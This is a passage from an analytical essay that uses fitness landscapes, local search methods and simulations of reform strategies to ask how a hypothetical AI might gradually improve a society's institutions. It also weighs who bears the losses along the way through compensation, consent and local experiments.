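How the scores are correlated also matters. In another biological model, Rough Mount Fuji, a state's score is the sum of a steady slope towards one particular state and a random bump. Srivastava and colleagues report that even a slight slope makes it highly likely that some upward route reaches that state. They conclude that the number of peaks is generally a poor guide to whether a climber can reach a high one. Gradual reform might therefore still suit a society with many peaks, if improvements in most domains tended to point the same way.

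### Going around a valley

Suppose a society has two domains and can run each by market or bureaucracy. Two markets score 50, two bureaucracies score 70, and the two mixed arrangements score 45 and 40. The two-market society is a lesser peak, because changing either domain alone lowers the score. On a landscape with many dimensions, there may be a way around a valley like this one.

The society may also have the option of a democratic vote. If a vote in the first domain scores 55 with a market in the second and 60 with a bureaucracy in the second, the society can climb from 50 to 55, then 60, then 70. This takes three reforms instead of two, but none makes things worse. Biologists call such a detour an *extra-dimensional bypass*.

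Adding options also creates more states, some of which may be peaks. With random scores, adding a third option to each of ten domains raises the expected number of peaks from 93 to 2,812, although the proportion of states that are peaks falls from 1 in 11 to 1 in 21. A society also cannot always switch directly from one option to another. Similarly, the genetic code prevents some amino acids in a protein from being replaced by certain others in a single mutation. Srivastava and colleagues note that such restrictions make high peaks less accessible.

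Even if an upward route exists, the climber may not take it. An early study of a gene in the bacterium *E. coli* found that only 18 of the 120 possible orders of five mutations raised fitness at every step. But a more recent study of an enzyme gene found a very rugged landscape where nearly all the high peaks could be reached from the same large set of starting points.

This evidence carries over to society only by analogy. Biologists can make thousands of variants of a gene and measure how well the bacteria grow, but nobody can do this with constitutions. Even the largest of these studies covers a tiny fraction of possible genomes. A population of bacteria can also try many mutations at once and loses very little when one fails, whereas a failed reform may affect everybody in a country. The mathematics does carry over. Many peaks can coexist with many upward routes, and few interactions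 do not guarantee an easy climb. Nobody yet knows which of these descriptions fits human institutions.

### When the only peak is too far away

*All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) points out that local search can fail by taking an enormous number of steps to reach a peak. This failure is less familiar than getting stuck on a lower peak, and it can happen even when the landscape has only one peak and a hill-climber has nowhere else to stop.

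This can be seen on a small scale in a society with three institutions where an AI always takes the smallest improvement:

| Step | State | Score | Reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 000 | 0 | |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | introduce the third institution |
| 2 | 011 | 2 | introduce the second |
| 3 | 010 | 3 | abolish the third |
| 4 | 110 | 4 | introduce the first |
| 5 | 111 | 5 | introduce the third again |
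| 6 | 101 | 6 | abolish the second |
| 7 | 100 | 7 | abolish the third again |

The society passes through all eight states, although the best one was a single step from the start. Every reform improves the society, but the first two make it less like the ideal. Gaus's conflict between improvement and resemblance to the ideal can therefore arise even on a landscape with only one peak, like this one.

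Mathematicians call this construction the Klee–Minty cube. With N institutions, the long route has 2ᴺ − 1 steps. For thirty institutions, at one reform a day, the route would take about 2.9 million years.

Steepest ascent would have reached the top of this small example immediately, but it is much slower on some other landscapes. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes a single-peaked landscape with 20 features on which steepest ascent takes 2,046 steps. Landscapes of this type always have an upward route with no more steps than features, so 20 steps would have been enough. Srivastava and colleagues also discuss a 2019 paper in which Kaznatcheev proved that the number of steps can grow faster than any power of the number of features. On one of his landscapes, with only 120 features, a climber taking one step per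 second would need more time than has passed since the Big Bang.

A better rule for choosing steps does not always help. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, showed that for K of 2 or more, some NK landscapes have starting points from which every upward route is exponentially long. If a widely held assumption in computer science is true, no method can find even a local peak on all such landscapes in a reasonable time. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* extends the finding about exponentially long routes to sparse networks of interaction. Pathwidth three means, roughly, that one can arrange the features in a line of overlapping groups of at most four, with every interaction inside a group.

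Mathematicians built these worst cases to be difficult. Srivastava and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether such landscapes are common in nature, or exist there at all. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez observe that local search seems to work well in practice, and describe kinds of landscape where it provably does. For example, if N yes/no features interact only in pairs and the network of pairs contains no loops, a climb takes at most N(N + 1)/2 steps. For thirty institutions, the limit is 465 reforms, which is large but not impossible.

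They also describe a broader class of landscapes, in which the features can be ordered so that the best setting for each depends only on the ones before it. A society would belong to this class if, for example, the best tax system depended on the constitution and the best welfare policy on the tax system, but never the reverse. Choosing improvements at random reaches the peak quickly on these landscapes, while steepest ascent can take exponentially long, probably because the largest immediate gains may come from reforms that a later change to an earlier feature will undo. An AI that suspected its society was like this would do better to settle the constitution first, even if welfare reform promised a larger immediate gain.

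### Flat ground and noisy scores

Real landscapes may also have *plateaus*, where neighbouring states have equal scores. A strict hill-climber stops there, like the AI that could raise fines only by 0.5 at a time. If it can also take steps that leave the score unchanged, it can continue, but the scores don't show which way to go. If 20 reforms raise the score only once a society has adopted all of them, the other 1,048,575 combinations all have the same score.

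Upward slopes don't guarantee that gradual improvement will succeed in a reasonable time. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, studied how long a population takes to find genetic sequences with a new function. They found that on many landscapes this time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even if there are broad upward slopes.

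Measurement error causes a different problem, and a smoother landscape can make it worse, because neighbouring societies differ less and it is harder to tell which is better. Suppose the true difference between two societies is 2 points, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The AI will then rank them in the wrong order about 39 per cent of the time. To be right 95 per cent of the time, it would need to average about 34 independent measurements of each, which is impractical if each measurement means waiting a year to see how a reform works.

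Steepest ascent is particularly vulnerable to measurement errors, because it picks whichever neighbour appears to be best. If a society has thirty neighbours exactly as good as it is, and the errors are again 5 points, the best-looking neighbour will on average appear about 10 points better than it really is. The AI would keep reforming a society it could not improve, and would record a large expected gain each time. An AI should therefore require a larger measured gain when it has compared more options, even though it will then reject some small but real improvements.

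### Ethics as a computational problem

Faster computers would help with some of this, but only up to a point. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) asks which moral problems a computer could solve with a realistic amount of time and memory. He starts with the example of choosing a salad at a salad bar. If the taste of a salad were just the sum of its ingredients, you could simply pick the ones you liked. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious and still be awful together, so to be sure of the best salad, you might have to consider every combination.

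With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 possible salads, which would take 34 years to imagine at one per second. Someone who could imagine a billion per second would need 13 days for 50 ingredients and about 37 years for 60. (The paper gives 37 billion years for 60, but that is the figure for one salad per second.)

Stenseke then examines problems from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. He finds that most are intractable, meaning that the work needed grows exponentially or faster with the size of the problem. Some are undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Working out what general rules require can also be intractable, so following rules doesn't easily avoid the difficulty. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and that a designer has to balance the quality of an answer against the time the machine takes to find it.

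The conclusion is right if a perfect machine has to find the best answer to every possible problem in a reasonable time. But a machine can still find the best answer to some problems. An AI can score all eight states of a three-institution society instantly, and some much larger problems have a structure that makes them easy. The results also concern how much computation it takes to find an answer from known values, whereas Gaus's complaint is that we don't know the values of distant societies, and more computing power would do little to change that.

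Hill-climbing is one way to make Stenseke's trade, since it gives up the guarantee of finding the best society so that far fewer societies need to be scored. Kaznatcheev's result means that on some landscapes, even a local peak can be impossible to reach in the time available. A designer therefore could not promise in advance that an AI would reach a peak, only that each correctly measured step would be an improvement. How good the society is when time runs out would then matter more than which peak it was heading for.

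## How much is lost by always stepping upward?

A hill-climber only has to know whether a neighbouring society is better than the present one to take a step. Political philosophers disagree about whether reformers need to know more than that. John Rawls wrote in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that a theory of the ideally just society gives reformers a long-term goal to work towards, usually in gradual steps. Amartya Sen argued against this view in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), saying that reformers can climb without knowing the highest peak and that knowing where it is would not be enough to get them higher. John Simmons (2010) defended Rawls by warning that reformers who don't aim for the highest peak may climb a lesser one.

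Sen and Simmons can both be right, because Sen's point is about comparing societies and Simmons's is about where a series of reforms ends. But their argument doesn't show how much a society loses by always stepping upward. It might get stuck often or rarely, and just below the ideal or far below it. Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (2026), in *Pursuing social progress*, used a computer simulation to put numbers on these possibilities. A real experiment would need two societies that agreed about everything except their strategy, and researchers would have to follow both for generations, then repeat the process from other starting points.

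### Three ways to cross a grid

The simulated agents move around a 33-by-33 grid of 1,089 states. The two dimensions can represent anything that describes a society, such as how widely it shares political power and how far it centralises its economy. An algorithm gives each state a score. It places between 1 and 19 peaks at random, makes one of them higher than the rest, and fills in the other scores so that they change gradually from state to state. The scores then stay fixed. An agent can step to any of the eight surrounding states, and one that walks off an edge reappears at the opposite edge.

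Hankins and colleagues compared three types of agent:

- A *climber* follows steepest ascent among its eight neighbours until it reaches a local optimum.
- An *ideal-oriented* agent knows where the ideal is. It picks out the three neighbours closest to the ideal and moves to the highest-scoring of those, even if that means going down. It stops when no neighbour is closer.
- A *random* agent moves to a random neighbour with probability 90 per cent and otherwise stops. If it happens to land on the ideal, it stays there.

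Suppose an agent is at a state that scores 40, and the ideal lies far away to the north-east. The three neighbours closest to the ideal are north (35), north-east (30) and east (38), while the neighbour to the west scores 45. The climber goes west and gains 5. The ideal-oriented agent goes east, the best of the three, and loses 2. A stricter version that always took the most direct route would go north-east and lose 10. Hankins and colleagues think few defenders of ideals would want this version.

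The experiment used 500 landscapes for each odd number of peaks from 1 to 19. On each landscape, 250 agents of each type started at random points, for a total of 1.25 million paths per type. The random agents did worse than the other two types on every measure, but they are easy to beat because they make only about nine moves before stopping and leave a high peak as readily as a low one.

### How far short the climbers fell

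Only 35 per cent of the climbers reached the ideal, and the average final score was 73 per cent of the ideal score. As Hankins and colleagues define it, that average covers all climbers, including those who reached the ideal and count as 100, so the rest must have averaged about 58 per cent. At one point, however, they describe the 73 per cent as the average value of the lesser peaks where climbers get stuck.

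These percentages depend on where the scale starts. If every score in the eight-state society rose by 100, state 100 would be worth 80 per cent of the best state instead of 60, with no change in the societies themselves. The share of the possible improvement that a climber achieves would stay the same. The average starting state in the simulation was worth about 24 per cent of the ideal, so the climbers gained 49 points out of a possible 76, or just under two-thirds. By this measure the eight-state society is much harsher on climbers than the grid, since a climb from 000 to 100 gains 10 points out of a possible 50.

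The averages also hide a large difference between landscapes. The last column below follows from the other two by arithmetic.

| Number of peaks | Climbers who reach the ideal | Average final score, all climbers | Average final score, those who fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 59% | about 11% |
| 9 or more | 29% | 78% | about 69% |
| All settings | 35% | 73% | about 58% |

Even on the one-peak landscapes in the first row, a climber can stop short of the peak. Hankins and colleagues explain in a footnote that their landscapes can contain plains and plateaus, where a climber may stall before it starts climbing. They also ran the simulation on landscapes where every state lies on a slope, and with one exception both strategies did better on every measure.

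Most of the loss on one-peak landscapes therefore occurs because the climber stops when no available step leads upward. Allowing level steps would probably prevent much of this loss.

As the number of peaks grows, fewer climbers reach the ideal but the average final score rises. With nine or more peaks, about seven climbers in ten fall short of the ideal, yet the average score is higher than on a landscape with only one peak. The average probably rises because more peaks on a grid of the same size leave less low ground to get stuck on. So we can't infer much about how much climbers lose from how often they get stuck.

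The 69 per cent figure depends on how high the algorithm set the lesser peaks, so it is not a finding about human societies. If those peaks had been half as high, the climbers would have lost far more. Hankins and colleagues do not claim to know how the real space of societies is arranged. They offer the first experiment as a baseline for comparing more complicated models.

### What heading for the ideal cost

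Every ideal-oriented agent reached the ideal in this first experiment, as the rule guarantees when nothing blocks the way. On average, 17 per cent of their steps led downward, and 12 per cent of the states on their paths were worse than the starting state. If each step takes a generation, about one generation in six makes society worse for the sake of the ideal, and about one in eight lives in a society worse than the original. With a single peak, only 10 per cent of steps led downward. That share rose to about 18 per cent with seven peaks and stayed there as the number of peaks grew further.

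The simulation counted the downward steps but didn't measure how far the score fell. Neighbouring states have similar scores, so each step down is small, but several in a row could add up to a large drop. We therefore can't tell from the results whether a typical sacrifice is more like a mild recession or a famine, and most people would want to know that before agreeing to one.

Hankins and colleagues summarised each path by averaging the scores of the states along it. They were somewhat surprised that the two strategies came out almost the same. One limitation of this average is that it excludes the time after the agent stops moving, when people are still living in the society where the reforms ended. The invented figures below show why that matters.

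| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climber's score | 50 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Climber's running total | 50 | 110 | 180 | 250 | 320 | 390 |
| Ideal-oriented agent's score | 50 | 30 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ideal-oriented agent's running total | 50 | 80 | 140 | 240 | 340 | 440 |

The climber stops in the third generation and the ideal-oriented agent in the fourth, and both paths have an average score of 60. The climber's society is ahead in total until the fourth generation. From the fifth it is behind, and it falls another 30 points behind with each generation that follows. A long future therefore favours the ideal-oriented agent much more than the path averages suggest. (Whether later gains can justify what the second generation goes through is a separate moral question.)

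### When some societies are impossible

A society may be possible in theory but unworkable in practice. To represent this, Hankins and colleagues removed between 3 and 39 per cent of the states at random and reran the simulation, this time with 16.25 million paths for each type of agent. A climber moves to the best neighbour that remains. An ideal-oriented agent still looks only at the three neighbours closest to the ideal, so it gets stuck if all three are missing.

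Across all these landscapes, 31 per cent of climbers and 67 per cent of ideal-oriented agents reached the ideal. The gaps did much more harm to the second group. With 6 per cent of states missing, 98 per cent of ideal-oriented agents still arrived, but with 18 per cent missing this fell to about 77 per cent, and with a third missing it was only 39 per cent. The climbers' success rate fell from about 32 per cent with 3 per cent of states missing to 28 per cent with 21 per cent missing, and to 18 per cent with 39 per cent missing. (These three figures do not quite fit the overall 31 per cent. If success never rises as more states go missing, the average can be at most about 29 per cent. The comparison between the strategies would survive a correction of that size.)

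When ideal-oriented agents fell short, they also did worse than climbers that fell short, ending at about 37 per cent of the ideal's value on average, compared with 56 per cent. About 6 per cent of all ideal-oriented agents stopped at a state worse than the one they started from, and this rose to 13 per cent when a third of the states were missing. A climber can't finish worse off than it started, because it never moves to a worse state.

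The ideal-oriented agents still had a higher average final score than the climbers, 79 per cent against 70, but this may not hold where obstacles are common. With a third of the states missing, the ideal-oriented average would be about 62 per cent if failures there end at the same 37 per cent as failures in general. The climbers averaged about 64 per cent even with 39 per cent of the states missing. So a reformer who expected many promising societies to be unworkable would have some reason to climb, even if only the final score mattered.

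Some of these failures occur because the agent can consider only its few closest neighbours. If it could also consider the fourth or fifth closest, it would often get around a gap. Hankins and colleagues hesitate to allow this, because an agent that moves sideways or backwards may no longer count as ideal-oriented. That is a fair concern in a debate about what ideals are for, but it gives the designer of an AI no reason to reject a detour that works.

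### Choosing between two lotteries

Hankins and colleagues sum up the second experiment as a choice between two lotteries. A society that adopts one of the strategies does not know what kind of landscape it is on, so it faces roughly these chances:

| | Climber | Ideal-oriented agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the ideal with few or no sacrifices | 31% | about 40% |
| Reaches the ideal after substantial, prolonged sacrifices | 0% | about 26% |
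| Falls short of the ideal | 69% | 33% |
| Average final score if it falls short | 56% | 37% |
| Average final score overall | 70% | 79% |

Hankins and colleagues' division of successful paths by number of downward steps rests on thin evidence. It comes from a sample of 100 ideal-oriented paths, of which 78 reached the ideal. Those 78 averaged three downward steps, which served as the dividing line; 46 had three or fewer and 32 had more. On those 32 paths, about a third of the steps led downward, and agents spent about a third of the path below their starting score.

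They also say that a climber never ends below 30 per cent of the ideal's value. That figure is the lowest final score in a sample of 100 climbers from the second experiment, and the sample was lucky, since its failures averaged 76 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for all the failures in that experiment. The first experiment used the same kind of landscapes, and its climbers that stalled on one-peak landscapes averaged only about 11 per cent, so many must have ended far below 30. A climber is guaranteed only to end no lower than it started, which is little help to a society that starts near the bottom.

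Anyone who cares only about the average final score should choose the ideal-oriented lottery, which is 9 points better. Someone with some aversion to risk would still choose it. Suppose they think that doubling a society's score matters equally wherever it starts, so that going from 20 to 40 is as important as going from 50 to 100. They would value the ideal-oriented lottery about as much as a guaranteed score of 72, and the climber's about as much as a guaranteed 67. This calculation gives every failure the average score for its group, so it leaves out the very worst outcomes. But it suggests that someone would have to be fairly cautious about the final score to prefer climbing.

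The case for the climber is stronger if losses along the way count separately. About six in ten ideal-oriented paths involve prolonged sacrifices, never reach the ideal, or both. A government might reasonably refuse to impose a known loss on its citizens for a two-in-three chance of a benefit to their grandchildren. It might also treat the present level of justice as a floor that no policy may knowingly go below. The climber's rule automatically meets both requirements, while the ideal-oriented rule meets neither.

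A society could also aim for something good enough instead of the ideal. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (2025) gives some support to this. In its model, an agent has a limited number of periods to search through possible strategies. It knows how rewards are distributed, but not how much each strategy earns. The agent does best by aiming above the average reward but below the maximum. Similarly, an AI that knew how high peaks usually are could keep looking for a better society after reaching a poor peak but settle for a fairly high one. The comparison is loose, because choosing a strategy from a set is easier than taking a whole society through everything in between.

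Hankins and colleagues do not choose between the lotteries. They say their model can make the choice more definite but that choosing still takes a moral judgement, which seems right. The figures also depend on a mixture of landscapes they picked for the purpose. A society with good evidence about its own surroundings should use that evidence instead of the averages.

### What carries over to an AI

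The ideal-oriented rule would work well in the eight-state society if we adapted it to consider only neighbours closer to 111. From 000 it introduces the first institution, just as steepest ascent does, and reaches 100. It then loses 2 points by moving to 110 and gains 42 by moving to 111. Steepest ascent never takes a step down, so it stops at 100 and ends 40 points lower. But the adapted rule only works because someone has told the AI that 111 is the best state.

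In the simulation, the ideal-oriented agents always know exactly where the ideal is but can judge the scores only of neighbouring states. Hankins and colleagues defend this assumption by saying that ideal theorists claim the same combination of knowledge. These theorists arrive at their ideal by reflecting on principles, without surveying all possible societies. The designers of an AI might do the same and give it a description of a perfectly just society as its target. The simulation shows how much such a target helps if it is correct, but sceptics like Gaus dispute that it would be.

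An ideal-oriented agent with a mistaken target walks to the wrong place and stops there. If that place is no better than a state picked at random, the agent scores about 24 per cent of the real ideal on average. Climbers don't use a target, so the mistake doesn't affect them, and they average 73 per cent when there are no obstacles. Aiming for the supposed ideal therefore gives a higher average only if the target is right at least roughly 64 per cent of the time. Treating a mistaken ideal as a random state is pessimistic, because it would probably still be a fairly good society. If it scored 60 per cent, the target would have to be right only about a third of the time.

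The scores in the simulation are also exact and permanent. A real AI would have to estimate them, and its reforms might change what people want. If its estimates were wrong, a climber could stop on an ordinary slope because it thought every neighbour was worse, or step downhill by mistake. With no obstacles, an ideal-oriented agent would still reach the ideal, because every move brings it closer whatever the scores are, but it would pass through worse states on the way. If the ideal moved as society changed, this advantage would shrink or disappear.

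Hankins and colleagues use only two dimensions, to keep the model easy to follow. A society with thirty yes/no institutions has far more ways around an obstacle, but also far more states where a climb could end, so it is hard to guess whether climbers would do better or worse there. They also assume that neighbouring societies have similar scores, but in the eight-state society, adding the third institution to 110 raises the score by 42. Finally, they scatter the missing states at random. Real obstacles may be clustered, for example if no dictatorship can sustain free markets, and clustered obstacles are harder to get around.

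The assumption that agents see only one step ahead fits an AI least well. Hankins and colleagues doubt that people could plan a complete route, partly because most states on the grid have hundreds of millions of paths to the ideal. But a computer doesn't need to list the paths, just as a satnav doesn't list every drive across a country. Given all 1,089 scores, a standard route-finding program could quickly find the path with the fewest downward steps, or the one whose lowest point is highest. The harder problem is learning the scores. A grid with ten dimensions instead of two, and 33 positions on each, has about 1.5 quadrillion states, and nobody could evaluate more than a tiny fraction of them.

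An AI could still look a few steps ahead. On the grid, an agent that sees two steps ahead can compare 24 states instead of 8, and one that sees sixteen steps ahead can see the whole grid. With thirty yes/no institutions, there are 465 societies within two reforms of the present one and 4,525 within three. Looking two reforms ahead would be enough to get from 100 to 111, if the AI was willing to pass through 110 or 101. Hankins and colleagues leave longer foresight for later research, so their results do not show how much of the climbers' loss a modest increase in foresight would recover.

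## How can an AI leave a lesser peak, and who bears the cost?

A population that has evolved to a lesser peak usually stays there. A mutation spreads only if it helps the organism that carries it, so a harmful mutation doesn't spread just because it would make a very useful one possible later. But people can plan for the later step. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster takes this to be a basic difference between evolution and human choice. He describes natural selection as a machine that maximises locally, and human beings as able to maximise globally.

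Elster identifies two abilities that natural selection lacks. *Waiting* means refusing an improvement now in order to make a bigger one later. An *indirect strategy* means accepting a loss now for the same reason. His simplest example is investment, in which people consume less this year to have more in later years.

Either ability would have helped the eight-state society. At 000, an AI that could wait would pass up the first institution and begin with the second, which leads to 111 without any loss. Once the society is at 100, waiting is useless because every neighbour is worse. The AI then needs an indirect strategy that makes the society worse off before it improves, so avoiding a lesser peak does less harm than leaving one.

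Elster allows that populations sometimes leave a peak by luck, when their environment changes, and the same could happen to a society. If a recession cut the score of 100 from 60 to 57 and left the other scores unchanged, then 110, at 58, would become an improvement. The AI would move there and then to 111, and would have no reason to return to 100 when the recession ended.

Elster expects planners to reach global maxima and thinks only their failures need explaining. That is optimistic for whole societies, because nobody has experience of a society that has never existed, whereas investors have long experience of what investment brings.

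### Five methods from computer science

An AI that looks two reforms ahead sees that 110 leads to 111, so it accepts the dip from 60 to 58 and then climbs to 100. If each state lasts a year, the society gets 158 points over two years, instead of the 120 it would have got by staying at 60. But the AI has to score 111 before anyone has lived in it.

The AI could also change the second and third institutions together, which takes the society straight from 100 to 111 and avoids the dip if both changes take effect at the same time. If one law takes effect a year before the other, people still spend that year at 110 or 101. The method also fails if the nearest better state needs more changes than the AI can make at once.

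In *simulated annealing*, named after the slow cooling of metal, the AI picks a neighbour at random, without looking ahead, and moves there if it scores higher. If the neighbour scores d points lower, the AI moves there with probability exp(−d/T), where T is the "temperature". Designers start with a high temperature and lower it gradually, so the search moves almost at random at first and mostly uphill later.

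| Temperature | Chance of accepting a loss of 2 | A loss of 10 | A loss of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 2 | 37% | 0.7% | 0.00003% |
| 0.5 | 2% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

At a temperature of 2, the AI leaves 100 on about one proposal in five. It goes back to 100 about half the time, and it reaches 111 after about 13 proposals on average. It then stays there, because the smallest step down from 111 loses 30 points. At a temperature of 10, it would leave 111, the best society, about once in every 38 proposals, so the designers have to lower the temperature.

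Another method is to restart from a random state and climb again. Six of the eight states lead to 111 under steepest ascent, so the chance of reaching it is 75 per cent with one restart and 94 per cent with two.

*Novelty search*, developed by the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, ignores the score and looks for whatever differs most from what has already been visited. This can help when following the score leads to a dead end, as in a maze where the spot closest to the exit is behind a wall. An AI that had visited 000 and 100 would go next to 110 or 101, and then to 111, which differs more from the earlier states than the alternatives do. It would then leave 111 too, because 111 would no longer be new.

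| Method | Lowest score the society may pass through | What the AI must score in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Looking two reforms ahead | 58 | 111 as well as the neighbours |
| Changing two institutions at once | none below 60 | 111 |
| Annealing | 50 | one neighbour at a time |
| Random restart | 50 | only neighbours, after the restart |
| Novelty search | 57 | nothing |

The methods that can keep the dip small depend on judging how good a society would be after two more reforms. The other methods require less knowledge but cause people more hardship.

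### Teams that are stuck in different places

A planner might also get help from someone who searches differently. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, define a problem solver as stuck at a solution if none of the alternatives the solver considers is better. A team is therefore stuck only where every member is stuck.

Suppose planner A changes one institution at a time by steepest ascent. Planner B always switches the second and third institutions together, introducing any that is missing and abolishing any that exists.

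| Team | States where it is stuck | Average final score over all eight starting states |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, or two copies of A | 100, 111 | 90 |
| B alone | 010, 110, 011, 111 | about 71 |
| A and B | 111 | 100 |

B is a much worse planner than A, but B can leave 100, and A can leave the three lesser states where B gets stuck. Adding B therefore helps more than adding a second A.

Hong and Page found a similar pattern in a simulation. They placed 2,000 positions on a circle and gave each a random score from 0 to 100. Each agent had three different numbers between 1 and 20. From any position, it checked the positions that many places ahead and moved whenever it found a higher score. Teams of the ten best agents reached an average of 93.5, while teams of ten random agents reached 96.1. With twenty agents per team and numbers only up to 12, the gap was smaller, with averages of 93.8 and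 94.7. They called this finding "diversity trumps ability" and proved a theorem giving conditions under which it holds.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It is false because an agent can move between two solutions with equal scores, so a team may keep moving without improving. It is trivial once we rule out ties because its assumptions already guarantee that all the agents together always find the best solution and that the best agent alone sometimes doesn't. The theorem then compares a team large enough to include every kind of agent with a team of copies of the best one.

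Thompson illustrates this with six agents. Fifty random picks will almost certainly include all six. The best fifty out of 10,000 picks will almost certainly be fifty copies of the top agent, which together do no better than one copy. An employer choosing among real applicants can't hire copies of the same person.

She also reran the simulation and confirmed that random teams did better, but she attributes this to randomness, which often improves algorithms. When she built teams with the highest possible diversity rating, they did worse than the typical random team.

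Her own lists of agents suggest a different explanation. Three of her ten best agents have the numbers 6, 10 and 17 in different orders, and the ten together check only 10 of the 20 possible distances. A random team that she lists checks 19. With random scores, the team of best agents gets stuck at about one position in 11, and the random team at about one in 20. Hong and Page's diversity rating doesn't reflect this overlap because it counts (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although both check the same distances. A team with the highest possible rating can check as few as 10 distances, so its poor result may reflect a bad measure of diversity.

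The dispute has continued. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* rejects Thompson's mathematical criticisms but values her remarks on randomness. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated the models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models don't reliably show when. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) attacks the political theorist Hélène Landemore's use of the theorem to defend democracy, arguing that the result also depends on the participants' ability.

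None of this affects the point about shared sticking places, which follows from the definitions. A thousand copies of an AI that consider the same moves from 100 are therefore no more useful than one.

But this point assumes that everyone can correctly score any proposal. Gaus accepts that other perspectives can free us from poor peaks, but doubts that we can always tell when they have. Planner B sees 111 as one step from 100, while planner A sees a society with two untested changes and may have no good way to judge it. More unusual proposals are more likely to lead off the peak, but they are also harder for others to evaluate.

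Real people also differ about what counts as better. Gaus imagines a radical atheist and an evangelical Christian who each regard the other as mad or wicked. They may still learn from each other through intermediaries. For example, the evangelical might talk to a Catholic scientist, who talks to a broad-minded secular scientist, who talks to the atheist. Such a chain can pass on an idea for a reform, but someone still has to work out what the reform would do.

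Gaus compares the search for justice to research at a manufacturer that assigns most of its teams to small improvements and a few to radical designs whose chances of success it can't estimate. The manufacturer can scrap a failed design before anyone buys it, but a society usually learns that an arrangement has failed from the experience of people living under it.

### What changes when people live through the steps

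A computer can discard every bad state it visits and keep the best, but a society can't restart this way. Even if it abolished the first institution and returned to 000, its people would have grown older, formed habits and made plans under that institution.

The score also doesn't show who bears a loss. Suppose V is the average welfare of 100 people. Under 100, everyone is at 60. Under 110, everyone might fall to 58, or ten people might fall to 40 while the other ninety stay at 60. The average is 58 in both cases, so an annealing AI at a temperature of 2 would accept either change with a probability of 37 per cent.

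Annealing is particularly hard to justify to those ten people. An AI that looked ahead could at least tell them what their loss was for. With annealing, the AI's designers have a reason for using the rule in general, but the AI has no reason to think that this loss will lead to an improvement, and about half its excursions from 100 don't.

It might be wrong, though. Suppose 110 scores 58 as expected, but 111 scores 45 instead of 100. The table compares ten years of the plan with ten years at 60, assuming one reform a year.

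| Outcome | Gain or loss over ten years |
|---|---|
| 111 scores 100 | +358 |
| 111 scores 45, and the society goes back through 110 | −19 |
| 111 scores 45, and the society can't go back | −137 |

An AI that cares only about the total should try the plan if its chance of working is above 5 per cent when the society can go back, or above 28 per cent when it cannot. But in the total, a large gain for some people can cancel a serious loss for others, and many people think that a government may not impose such losses however large the gain.

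### Can compensation or consent make it fair?

One answer is to compensate the losers. In the example, ten people lose 20 points each for a year, or 200 in all. If the other ninety make up the loss in the same year, each of them falls by about 2.2 points, which only moves the loss to them. But if the society can borrow 200 points from the following year, when its total will be 10,000, it can keep all 100 people at 60 during the dip and still have an average of 98 afterwards, ignoring interest.

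The compensation has to reach the people who lose. Economists often use a weaker test, which a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The move from 100 to 111 through 110 passes that test even if the ten people receive nothing.

No compensation can make up for some losses, such as a death or a child's missed schooling. Borrowing also works only if the gain is real. If 111 turns out to score 45, the society has to repay its debt in a poorer year, and the people who pay may not be those who made the decision.

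Consent can address some losses that money can't, because people may knowingly accept a risk to themselves. It works best when people can join a reform one by one or in small groups, as families did when they pledged to stop binding their daughters' feet, and less well when the whole constitution changes. If everyone has to agree, a single person can block the change and keep the society at 100. If a majority is enough, the ninety people who lose nothing can consent on behalf of the ten who would be worse off.

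People may approve of a reform only because they have got used to it, like the residents of the town with long or short working hours. The AI would therefore have to ask people before the reform, though children and people not yet born can't answer. It would also have to give honest odds, including the chance that the dip leads to no improvement.

### Reforms as experiments

The other way to limit the loss is to let only a few people take the step first. Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, argues that we are much better at judging a reform after trying it than at predicting its effects. He therefore treats proposed reforms as hypotheses that may be worth trying. If one district with 1 per cent of the population tries a reform, the other 99 per cent avoid the dip and everyone can learn from the result.

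Barrett thinks some experiments are impermissible, for example because they impose severe risks on people who haven't volunteered or because their burdens systematically fall on the disadvantaged. An AI that chose the district where a failure would lower V least might repeatedly pick a poor district. Barrett has since written with the philosopher Allen Buchanan about social experimentation in an unjust world, where the power to choose who goes first is especially easy to abuse.

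A small trial may also mislead, because a district that tries 111 still shares a currency, a labour market and a border with the rest of the country, which stays at 100. Barrett points out that small experiments may not scale up, and that radical ones change so many things that it is hard to tell which change caused the result.

A society on a lesser peak faces a further problem. If the district adds only the second institution, or only the third, its score will fall. A government that kept successful trials and ended failed ones would reject each institution in turn and return to a score of 100, with good evidence at every stage. The trial has to include both institutions together.

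A federation can get around this if its regions start from different places. Suppose three regions inherit their institutions independently and at random from the eight states, and each follows steepest ascent. The chance that at least one reaches 111 is over 98 per cent. The others can then see what life there is like and copy its institutions. This gives a society most of the benefit of random restarts without anyone having to discard a working constitution, although the regions that copy 111 may still have to get worse before they improve.

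### Institutions that learn

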